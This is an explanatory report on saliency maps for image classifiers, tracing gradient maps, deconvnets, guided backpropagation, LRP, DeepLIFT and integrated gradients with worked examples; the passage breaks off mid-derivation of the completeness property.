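# Saliency maps for image classifiers and how they became the reference point for interpretability

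## What is a saliency map, and what does it claim to show?

A saliency map is a heatmap over a machine-learning model's input that marks how much each part of the input mattered to the output. The model is usually an image classifier, a program that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "volcano" or "coffee cup", and the map is brightest over the pixels the label depended on. Researchers have devised many ways to compute these maps and many names for them. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, lists "sensitivity map", "pixel attribution map" and "feature relevance" among others.

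Saliency maps are a tool of interpretability, the part of machine learning that tries to explain why trained models produce their outputs. They were among the field's first widely used tools for deep neural networks. People who built later tools often copied them, compared their own results with them, or tried to avoid their faults.

### The older meaning of the term

Long before anyone applied the term to classifiers, vision scientists used "saliency map" to mean a prediction of where a person will look. Koch and Ullman (1985), in *Shifts in selective visual attention*, proposed that the primate visual system registers simple properties such as colour, orientation and direction of movement in parallel across the whole scene. Attention then goes to the most conspicuous place, and moves to the next most conspicuous once the system suppresses the first.

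Itti, Koch and Niebur turned this into a working program in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (1998). The program computes 42 grids of local contrast from a photograph (six for brightness, 12 for colour and 24 for orientation) and merges them into a single map of how much each location stands out from its surroundings. In one of their photographs, the map peaked at an orange telephone box, mostly because of its colour.

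That program has no classifier or classes, so the telephone box stands out whatever anyone wants to know about the picture. In the newer sense, which the rest of this report uses, a saliency map depends on a trained model and on which of its outputs is chosen. The same photograph can give one map for "telephone box" and a different map for "bicycle". If the model doesn't use the telephone box, a correct map is dark there, even if the box is brightly painted.

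### From pixels to class scores

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so each 224 by 224 pixel image that *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used as network input contains 150,528 numbers. A classifier is a function that takes these numbers and returns one number, the class score, for each possible class. The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer.

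Nearly all the classifiers in the early literature on saliency maps are convolutional networks. In a typical one, studied by Zeiler and Fergus, the first layer slides 96 small filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of weights covering 7 by 7 pixels. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums for one filter form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. An operation called ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, and a pooling step shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

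Later layers do much the same to the feature maps below them, so their filters respond to combinations of simpler patterns. Zeiler and Fergus found filters for corners in the second layer, for textures such as mesh in the third, and for dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth. The last layers combine these responses into the class scores, 1,000 in this case.

The softmax operation then usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred to use the scores themselves, because the probability of a class can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. A map computed from probabilities could therefore highlight evidence against "cat" when someone wants to see the evidence for "dog".

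A training program sets the network's weights. It shows the network labelled images, measures the error in the network's answers and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. To find that direction, it needs a gradient, which is the list of rates at which one quantity changes when each of the numbers it depends on changes slightly. Backpropagation computes gradients by starting at the output and working backwards through the layers. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights, but the same procedure can hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels. This gives one number for each input value, and the gradient maps that Simonyan and colleagues introduced in 2013 are made from these numbers.

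### Why the need arose after 2012

Starting in 2006, Fei-Fei Li, later a professor at Stanford, built ImageNet, a collection of photographs labeled by paid online workers. She hoped it would cover every noun in English. In 2010 she started the yearly ImageNet competition that prompted this work. Hsu (2025) recounts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that the best systems improved only marginally over the first two years.

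The winner in 2012 was a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, later called AlexNet. Its five best guesses missed the correct label on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Hsu writes that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards.

The field had quickly adopted a kind of model it could not interpret. AlexNet has 60 million weights. Zeiler and Fergus complained a year later that there was "little insight" into how such networks reached their results, and that without it the search for better ones was trial and error. They also worried that a network with a good test result might be relying on the background that usually comes with an object instead of recognising the object, which accuracy on similar photographs cannot rule out.

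In *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) traces the difficulty to two properties. The computation between input and output is long and hard to follow, and each input means little on its own. If a simple medical model uses age, weight and heart rate, a doctor can dispute the number attached to "age", but would have no basis for disputing the number attached to the red value of the pixel in row 112, column 80. A heatmap deals with both problems by skipping the intermediate computation and arranging the pixel values as a picture, where a person can see shapes.

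### A classifier with three pixels

For one class of models no special method is necessary. Suppose an image has only three pixels, and a linear classifier computes the score of a class as

score = 2·x₁ − 1·x₂ + 0·x₃

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the brightness values of the pixels. Brighten the first pixel by 0.1 and the score rises by 0.2. Brighten the second by 0.1 and the score falls by 0.1. The third can take any value without effect. All of this holds for every possible image, so the weights 2, −1 and 0 are a complete account of what each pixel does. Simonyan and colleagues began from this case: in a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight is its importance.

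Adding a single ReLU changes the score to ReLU(2·x₁ − x₂). In an image with pixel values 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, the sum inside the brackets is 0.8. The ReLU leaves it unchanged, so small changes to the pixels have the same effects as before (2, −1 and 0). In an image with values 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, the sum is −0.7. The ReLU turns it into zero, so small changes to the pixels have no effect. The classifier now has two sets of effective weights, and the image determines which set applies.

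AlexNet has about 650,000 artificial neurons, nearly all of them followed by a ReLU, and each photograph leaves a different set of them above zero, so such a network has no fixed list of pixel weights. The weights in its layers can be inspected, but they are no substitute. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017) explains why using a 22-layer network, where the weights of the input layer leave out most of the logic and the weights of deeper layers apply to quantities that have no meaning for a person.

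What does exist is a list of weights that holds near one particular image, and that list is the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues approximated the class score around a given image I₀ by a linear function,

S(I) ≈ w·I + b

where w is the gradient of the score S at I₀ and b is a constant. For a linear classifier w is simply the list of weights. For a deep network it changes from image to image, and the approximation is reliable only for small changes to the pixels.

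### Three questions for one picture

Even for the linear classifier, "how much did this pixel matter?" is ambiguous. Here are its workings on the darker of the two images:

| Pixel | Weight | Value in the image | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| x₂ | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The weights and the last column rank the pixels differently, and both rankings are correct because they measure different things. The weights show how much the score would change if a pixel changed, and x₁ ranks first. The last column shows how much each pixel contributed to the score of −0.7, which is the sum of its entries, and there x₂ dominates.

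Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues illustrate the split with an investment example in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). An investor puts $100,000 into a fund that multiplies it by 1.05 over ten years and $1,000 into another that multiplies it by 10. The next dollar should go into the second fund, but $105,000 of the final $115,000 came from the first.

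A map of what would change the classifier's score and a map of what contributed to it can highlight different objects in the same photograph. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a picture of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. A map of what would change the score is likely to highlight the flowers, because altering those pixels to uncover more of the bird would raise the score for "rooster". A map of contributions should mark the red comb and wattle, since they are evidence of a rooster and the flowers are not.

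Contributions must be measured relative to a reference input, called a baseline. The table above implicitly uses a black image, in which every pixel is zero. A saliency method is called an attribution method if its values are meant to add up to a total, typically the image's score minus the baseline's score.

The shares are easy to work out in a linear model, but they may not be well defined in a deep network. For example, the score ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both pixels are 1, and blacking out either pixel drops it to 0. The two effects add up to 2, but there is only a score of 1 to divide between the pixels. Giving each pixel half is a reasonable convention, but it understates the effect of removing one. Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this for the attribution methods they compared. The values match the effect of removing pixels, for every possible group of pixels, only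 if the model behaves linearly, because one number per pixel cannot represent interactions between pixels.

A viewer may also take the map as showing where the object is, which is a question about the photograph rather than the model. Simonyan and colleagues wrote that one could expect the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object, although their network had learned only from image labels, not object locations. But in *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov and colleagues called the match between raw gradient maps and the regions a person would pick out "rough at best".

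A saliency map may match the object poorly for two reasons. The map may be wrong about the classifier, or the classifier may recognise boats by the water around them. In the second case, a map that highlights the water explains the classifier accurately, even though it is useless for finding boats. A test that rewards maps for highlighting the object therefore assumes that the classifier relies on the object, when Zeiler and Fergus wanted to investigate whether it does.

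### Faithfulness and plausibility

That last difficulty reflects the difference between faithful and plausible explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) described for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and which applies equally to image classifiers. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg regard one that is plausible but unfaithful as potentially the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that reads well but has nothing to do with how the model reached the prediction.

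Jacovi and Goldberg reject asking people which maps look right as a test of whether a map is faithful to the model, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Ancona and colleagues add that judging by eye is biased, since viewers favour maps that match their expectations over maps that may be closer to what the network does.

The textbook chapter on saliency maps gives an example in which a network correctly labelled a photograph of ramen as "soup bowl". One method highlighted the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while another highlighted the egg and the upper part of the bowl. Both explanations are plausible, and there is no known correct explanation to check them against.

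Measuring whether explanations help people also doesn't establish whether they reflect what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlighted words looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights carried no information about which words the model had used.

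The remaining option is to treat a heatmap as a claim about the model and test it against the model, for example by erasing the parts it marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass such tests everywhere. An explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out, so a determined critic can always find an input for which it is wrong. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. They suggest that a method might be good enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but fail on question answering.

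## How were the first gradient maps made?

The 2013 paper on gradient maps by Simonyan and colleagues cited two earlier papers that computed gradients with respect to a model's input, one to explain individual decisions and the other to draw what a unit inside a network responds to. Researchers in Denmark and the United States had used the name "saliency map" for neural networks even earlier, in 1995, but with a different definition.

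### Saliency maps of brain scans

In *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps* (1995), Mørch, Kjems and colleagues trained a network on PET scans, which are three-dimensional images of brain activity. Eight people each had eight scans while moving their eyes at different rates, and the network learned to predict the rate from the scan. Each scan contained 34,863 usable measurements (voxels), so the network had more than 500 times as many inputs as there were scans. The researchers wanted to know which voxels mattered to the prediction.

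They defined the saliency of a voxel as the amount by which the network's training error rises when that voxel is missing from every scan. Calculating this exactly would have meant removing each voxel in turn and retraining the network 34,863 times. They left out the retraining and estimated the rise with a Taylor expansion, which predicts how a function behaves near a point from its rates of change at that point. On three slices of the brain, the estimates looked almost identical to the effect of removing the voxels without retraining.

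The largest cluster of salient voxels lay in the visual cortex, which agreed with other analyses of the same scans. For a second network, which distinguished rest from a finger-movement task, the salient voxels lay in the primary sensory-motor cortex.

Mørch and colleagues took the word "saliency" from Optimal Brain Damage, a method for shrinking networks by deleting the weights that affect the error least. Their maps measure error over a whole training set, so each network has a single map, which doesn't explain individual scans. Lars Kai Hansen, a member of the team, later co-wrote *Visualization of nonlinear kernel models in neuroimaging by sensitivity maps* (Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues, 2011), which used a similar map, called a "sensitivity map", as a global summary of a classifier.

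### Explaining one decision at a time

A global summary can hide the reasons for individual decisions. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) showed this in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* with a classifier that separated one species of iris from two others by petal and sepal size. One of the other two species was distinguished by its smaller petals, and the other by its larger petals. In an average over all the flowers, these two reasons could cancel out.

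Baehrens and colleagues computed the gradient of the probability that the classifier assigns to a class at each data point, and called this gradient an explanation vector. A small increase in an input raises the probability if its entry in the vector is positive and lowers it if the entry is negative. The entry's absolute value gives the strength of the effect.

When the inputs are pixels, an explanation vector can be displayed as an image. For handwritten digits on a 16 by 16 grid, the image showed which strokes to add to a 2, and which to erase, to make the classifier label it an 8. The classifier was a support vector machine, which returns a label without a probability, so Baehrens and colleagues trained a second classifier to imitate it and used the second classifier's gradient. The two classifiers disagreed on 2% of the test images.

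In chemistry they could check the gradients against outside knowledge. They trained a model to predict, from counts of 142 molecular fragments, whether a compound causes mutations. Chemists already knew that ten of these fragments promote mutations and five suppress them. Across 4,512 test compounds, the gradients were generally positive for nine of the ten promoters and negative for all five suppressors. The tenth promoter appeared in few compounds in the data. The gradients also reproduced the finding that epoxides promote mutations in most compounds but not in steroids.

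The agreement between the gradients and the chemistry is reassuring about the model and the method together. If they had disagreed, this test could not have shown whether the method was wrong or the model had learned the wrong chemistry.

Baehrens and colleagues also described where their method fails. In the middle of a cluster of similar examples, the probability may be at its peak or flat, so the gradient is zero. These can be the examples the classifier is most certain about.

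### Images that excite a unit

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues used gradients to create images that would show what a unit (a single artificial neuron) deep inside a network responds to. Their program starts with random pixels, computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to those pixels, and uses it to change the image slightly so that the activation rises. It then rescales the image, so that the activation can't grow through higher contrast alone, and repeats these steps until the activation levels off.

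Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts on networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 by 12 patches of photographs. Most starts led to roughly the same image, which surprised them because a unit's activation could have had many separate peaks. Some of the images looked like rough digits and others like corners. But with patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the starts no longer converged on one image, and the researchers suspected that units trained on large images might have no simple picture.

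Simonyan and colleagues applied the procedure to a convolutional network that they had trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They chose the class scores as the units to excite. For a class c, they looked for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the class score, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ controls how heavily large pixel values count against the image. The resulting pictures combine different aspects of a class's appearance.

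Simonyan and colleagues preferred scores to probabilities because a class's probability can rise when another class's score falls, and that reason applies here too. If "goose" and "ostrich" are the only classes and each has a score of 2, lowering the ostrich score to 0 raises the probability of "goose" from 50% to 88%. A program that maximises the probability of "goose" can therefore raise it just by removing ostrich features. When they tried maximising the probability, the class was less prominent in the images.

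A similar problem affects maps of real photographs. The gradient of a softmax probability P_c is

∇P_c = P_c · (∇S_c − Σₖ Pₖ∇Sₖ)

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sum is an average of the gradients of all the class scores, weighted by the probabilities of the classes. When the network is almost certain of class c, this average is almost the same as ∇S_c, so the bracket shrinks towards zero and the map fades. This is the flat region that Baehrens and colleagues had described. The gradient of the class score itself does not vanish just because the network is certain.

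### The 2013 map, step by step

Simonyan and colleagues' linear approximation of the class score near a photograph I₀ is a first-order Taylor expansion:

S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + w·(I − I₀)

The formula multiplies the change in each input value by its rate w, then adds the results to the original score. "First-order" means the formula treats these rates as constant.

The three-pixel classifier ReLU(2·x₁ − x₂) shows where such a formula is accurate and where it fails. At pixel values 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, the score is 0.8 and w is (2, −1, 0). If x₁ falls to 0.5, the formula gives a score of 0.6, which is exactly right. If x₁ falls to 0.1, it gives −0.2, but the ReLU makes the true score 0.

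Backpropagation computes all the rates in a single backward pass. A colour image has three rates per pixel, but the map needs one value per pixel, so Simonyan and colleagues ignored the signs and kept the largest of the three:

M = max(|w_red|, |w_green|, |w_blue|)

A pixel with rates of 0.02 for red, −0.05 for green and 0.01 for blue gets the value 0.05. The map shows that the score is sensitive to this pixel, but not which colour is responsible or whether increasing that colour would raise or lower the score. Simonyan and colleagues interpret the bright pixels as those that need to change the least to affect the score the most.

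In the last step, Simonyan and colleagues computed a map for each of ten versions of a photograph (crops from the four corners and the centre, plus their mirror images) and averaged the maps. This follows a practice from classification, where networks of this kind usually process ten such versions and average the predictions.

### The first test was finding objects

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet competition. A program could make five guesses per photograph, each with a label and a box around the object, and a guess counted only if both were right. Entrants could train on photographs in which people had drawn boxes, but Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on labels alone and derived the boxes from its saliency maps.

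The map might highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, so a box around its brightest pixels could be too small. The procedure therefore took the map's brightest 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and its darkest 30% as samples of the background's. GraphCut, a standard segmentation program, used these samples to divide the whole photograph into object and background. The box went around the largest connected region classified as object.

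This method, which had not trained on boxes, got 46.4% of the test photographs wrong. The winner, a New York University system that had trained on boxes, got 29.9% wrong. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists no other teams for the task. Simonyan and colleagues compared the result with their group's 2012 entry, which had trained on boxes and got 50.0% wrong on the same data.

That comparison makes the maps look better than they were, because Oxford VGG had also switched to a much better classifier. In its slides for the 2012 competition, the group gave its classifier's error as about 27%, compared with 17.7% for its 2013 network. These figures imply that the 2012 system drew an acceptable box for roughly 68% of the photographs it had labelled correctly, and the saliency method did so for roughly 65%. The maps were thus nearly as good at locating objects as a system trained to do so, and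 the lower total error came from the better labels.

The paper has no other numerical test of the maps. Its authors did not check whether the class score depended on the highlighted pixels.

### Running the network backwards

Zeiler and Fergus had produced similar pictures by a different method in a paper that appeared a month earlier. They wanted to see which pattern in a photograph had activated a particular filter. Their deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, starts from one chosen activation in a trained network and sets every other activation in that layer to zero. It then sends the signal backwards to the pixels, reversing each layer's pooling, ReLU and filtering as far as possible.

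Pooling keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so no procedure can reverse it exactly. The deconvnet uses a record of where each largest value came from, which Zeiler and Fergus call a switch. If a neighbourhood contains the values 1, 5, 2 and 3, pooling keeps the 5 and the switch records the second position. On the way back, the deconvnet sends the signal to the second position and sets the other three to zero.

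At a ReLU, the deconvnet sets negative values in the backward signal to zero. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that feature maps contain no negative values after a ReLU, so their reconstructions shouldn't either. The deconvnet then applies the network's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

The deconvnet's pictures could show what the photographs that most strongly activated a filter had in common. The patches that most strongly activated one fifth-layer filter seemed unrelated, but the deconvnet showed that the filter was responding to the grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus checked the pictures by covering parts of photographs with a grey square. A filter's activity dropped when the square hid the pattern shown in its picture.

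They also used the pictures to improve AlexNet. Its first-layer filters picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. Its second layer showed artefacts, which they traced to the large steps the first-layer filters took across the image. They reduced the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the step from four pixels to two, and the error of a single network fell by 1.7 percentage points.

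Zeiler's company, Clarifai, won the ImageNet classification task in 2013 and, in its description for ImageNet, credited the same technique for its choice of architecture. These results are evidence that the pictures exposed real faults in the filters. They are not evidence either way on whether a picture correctly explains why a network gave a particular photograph its label.

### Three rules for a ReLU

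Simonyan and colleagues compared the deconvnet with the gradient operation by operation and showed that the two computations differ only at the ReLU. At a filtering step, both use the flipped filters. At a pooling step, the output depends only on the largest value in the neighbourhood, so the gradient goes to that value's position, which is also where the deconvnet's switch sends its signal.

A ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the gradient keeps the backward signal only where the forward input was positive. The deconvnet keeps the backward signal only where that signal is positive, regardless of the forward input.

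Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two conditions. Their method, guided backpropagation, keeps the signal only where the forward input and the backward signal are both positive. The table applies the three rules to the same four units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Backward signal | −1 | 4 | 5 | −3 |
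| Gradient | −1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Unit 1 is active, and raising its activation would lower the class score. The gradient keeps this negative effect, while the other two rules remove it. Unit 2 is inactive, so it contributed nothing to this photograph's score, and a small change to its input would not affect the score. The gradient there is therefore zero, but the deconvnet passes on a signal of 4. All three rules keep the signal at unit 3 and block it at unit 4.

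### Why guided backpropagation gives cleaner pictures

Springenberg and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether convolutional networks need pooling. On small images, their networks without pooling performed as well as or better than comparable networks with it. But a network without pooling has no switches, and the deconvnet produced no sharp, recognisable structure for its higher layers. Guided backpropagation did, because it uses a record of which ReLUs the photograph activated, and this makes the picture depend on the photograph much as the switches would.

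To compare guided backpropagation directly with the deconvnet, Springenberg and colleagues added pooling to the trained network so that the deconvnet had switches to use. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures on another network that had used pooling from the start. They made all these comparisons by eye.

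The maps look clean because the method applies the rule at every layer. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel stands out only if at least one path from it to the output passes only through active units and has a positive effect at every step. This leaves far more pixels at zero than in a gradient map.

Some of the pixels that guided backpropagation deletes affect the score. Suppose a unit lowers the score for "cat", and brightening a pixel weakens that unit. Brightening the pixel then raises the score, and the gradient includes this effect. Guided backpropagation removes the effect because the backward signal at that unit is negative.

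Springenberg and colleagues noted that neither their method nor the deconvnet computes a true gradient. The Taylor expansion therefore does not apply to either method's maps, so multiplying a map's values by small changes to the pixels does not, in general, predict the change in the score.

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie and Zhang (2018) argued from a mathematical analysis that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet essentially recover parts of the input image, which is unrelated to the network's decision. This would explain why their pictures are easier to interpret than gradient maps but change less from one class to another. Guided backpropagation later failed a test in which researchers scrambled a network's weights.

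Such pictures can still look convincing to specialists. In *Decoding and mapping task states of the human brain via deep learning*, researchers used guided backpropagation to find the voxels a network used to classify brain scans. For several tasks, including language and movement, the maps resembled those from a standard statistical analysis. If Nie and Zhang are right that guided backpropagation partly recovers the input, it could highlight the same regions whichever voxels the network had used, so the resemblance is weak evidence of which ones it did use.

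## How did later methods try to repair the raw gradient?

Guided backpropagation gives cleaner pictures than the gradient, but the values it assigns to pixels have no clear meaning. Between 2015 and 2017, several research groups proposed methods whose values are easier to define. They were responding to complaints that gradient maps look noisy and that the gradient can be zero at a pixel that matters.

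### Noise and saturation

The gradient map of a photograph usually has bright specks scattered across both the object and the background. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov and colleagues investigated whether the specks could arise because the gradient changes sharply when the image changes slightly. They altered a photograph in small steps by adding noise too faint for a person to see. The network labelled every version correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel changed sharply from step to step. ReLUs make such jumps likely, because each one that switches on or off changes the network's effective weights. Smilkov and colleagues left open the possibility that the specks are accurate and the network relies on scattered pixels.

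The second complaint concerns saturation, which occurs when a score rises and then levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated it with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

As x rises from 0 to 1, the score also rises from 0 to 1. When x is above 1, the ReLU outputs zero and the score stays at 1. Suppose x is the brightness of a pixel, with 0 for black, and the pixel's value is 2. The score is 1, and it would be 0 if the pixel were black, so the pixel accounts for the whole score. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, because it measures only the effect of small changes in brightness, not the pixel's total contribution.

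Real classifiers saturate too. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, gradually brightened photographs from black and recorded the scores of a network trained on ImageNet. The score of the correct class rose early and then flattened, barely changing near full brightness.

### Multiplying the gradient by the input

The simplest repair multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of the input:

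Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, multiplying the gradient by the input gives weight times value, which is each pixel's contribution to the score. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, pointed out that this formula implicitly compares the image with an all-zero one. It estimates the effect of setting each pixel to zero by assuming that the gradient stays constant as the pixel changes.

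That assumption fails under saturation. In the one-pixel example, the formula gives 2 × 0 = 0, an estimate that blacking out the pixel would change nothing.

Shrikumar and colleagues used the function ReLU(x − 10) to illustrate a second failure. The −10 is a bias, a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs. When x rises from just below 10 to just above it, the output barely changes, but the contribution that gradient times input assigns to x jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10, and the bias receives a contribution of −10.

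Maps made this way usually look sharper than plain gradient maps, but some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues noted that an edge between black and white in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. They also noted that a pixel with the value zero always gets zero in the map, so if zero stands for black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

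### Sharing out the score layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and divides it up. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, gave the output neuron a "relevance" equal to the class score. Each neuron then passes its relevance back to the neurons that feed it, until all of it reaches the pixels. The conservation rule requires every layer to have the same total:

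f(x) = sum of relevance in the last hidden layer = … = sum of relevance over the pixels

Conservation alone does not settle who gets what. As Bach and colleagues showed, a rule could give every pixel the same sign as the score and still satisfy it, and then no pixel could ever count as evidence against the answer. Their basic formula therefore shares out relevance in proportion to what each neuron supplied:

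relevance sent from k to i = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k, and the sum covers all the neurons that feed k.

A network with two pixels and two hidden neurons is enough to follow the calculation:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂), score = h₁ + h₂

With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, h₁ is 4, h₂ is 1 and the score is 5. The hidden neurons therefore receive relevances of 4 and 1. Each pixel contributed half of the sum in h₁, so each receives 2 from h₁. The first pixel contributed −1 to the sum in h₂ and the second contributed 2, so they receive −1 and 2 from h₂.

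| | From h₁ | From h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The formula becomes unstable when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. If they are 100 and −99.9, the denominator is 0.1, and the two inputs receive 1,000 and −999 times the neuron's relevance. Bach and colleagues proposed two remedies. The ε-rule moves the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε, but loses some relevance. The αβ-rule distributes relevance separately among the positive and negative inputs, with a fixed weight for each group.

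Biases also receive a share of the relevance, which can leave none for a saturated input. In the one-pixel example, the score of 1 is the constant 1 minus a ReLU output of 0, so the ε-rule assigns all the relevance to the constant and none to the pixel. LRP with this rule therefore does not deal with saturation in this example, although Sundararajan and colleagues listed LRP among the methods that do.

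LRP does not need derivatives, so Bach and colleagues could also apply it to an older kind of classifier that counts small visual patterns. The maps for "aeroplane" highlighted blue sky, which other researchers had already suspected of influencing classifiers trained on the same photographs. The maps for "cat" highlighted fur, but also wood and plaster with a similar texture.

### Comparing each neuron with a reference

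DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, runs the network on the image and on a reference input, then explains the difference between the two scores. (Their "reference" is what other researchers call a baseline.) The contributions C of the inputs must satisfy

Σᵢ Cᵢ = S(image) − S(reference)

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule replaces the slope of each ReLU with the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. It then multiplies these ratios and the network's weights backwards through the layers, much as backpropagation multiplies slopes.

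In the one-pixel example with a reference of 0, x rises by 2, so the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the change in output to the change in input is −1/−2, or ½. The two minus signs in the formula for f cancel, so the pixel's contribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full difference between the image's score and a black pixel's score.

The Rescale rule can assign credit misleadingly when the effect of one input depends on another. For example, a network can compute the smaller of two inputs as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If x₁ is 1, x₂ is 3 and both reference values are zero, the output is 1, and the Rescale rule credits all of it to x₁, even though the output would have been zero if x₂ had stayed at zero. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel, which measures the effect of a neuron's positive inputs with and without its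 negative inputs, does the same for the negative inputs, and averages the results. In this example, it gives each input half the credit. RevealCancel approximates Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit.

Shrikumar and colleagues compared the methods by using each one to choose up to 20% of the pixels in a handwritten digit, which they then erased to try to turn it into another digit, such as an 8 into a 3. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel chose the most effective pixels. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, did about as well as gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues took this as a sign that saturation was uncommon in this network.

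They also trained a network on artificial DNA sequences in which they had planted the binding patterns of two proteins. One of its tasks was to detect whether both were present. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave one of the planted patterns no positive credit. Using RevealCancel on the network's fully connected layer corrected this. The test is more informative than judging photographs by eye because the researchers knew which letters determined the right answer, though a network might still reach that answer in a way they did not intend.

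### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues objected to DeepLIFT and LRP because two networks that always give the same output can get different attributions. They gave this pair:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g compute the same function, since their inner parts differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both output 0. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ for f, but 2 and −1 for g, because it builds its ratios from each network's inner steps. Sundararajan and colleagues required attributions to depend only on the function a network computes, and they called this requirement, which ordinary gradients satisfy, implementation invariance.

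Their own method, integrated gradients, takes gradients at many points instead of one. It moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the image x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The input is the baseline when α is 0 and the image when α is 1. With a black baseline, values of α in between produce dimmer copies of the image. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions, 1.5 and −0.5, for both f and g above.

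In the one-pixel example, x goes from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying that by the change in x gives 2 × ½ = 1, the same result as DeepLIFT. The pixel gets credit for raising the score early on the path, although the score no longer responds to it at the end.

The attributions always add up to the change in score, a property called completeness. The proof follows the score along the path. Write

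F(α) = S(x′ + α(x − x′))

so that F(0) is the score of the baseline and F(1) the score of the image. By the chain rule, the rate at which F changes is the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's gradient times the distance that pixel has to travel:

F′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂S/∂xᵢ

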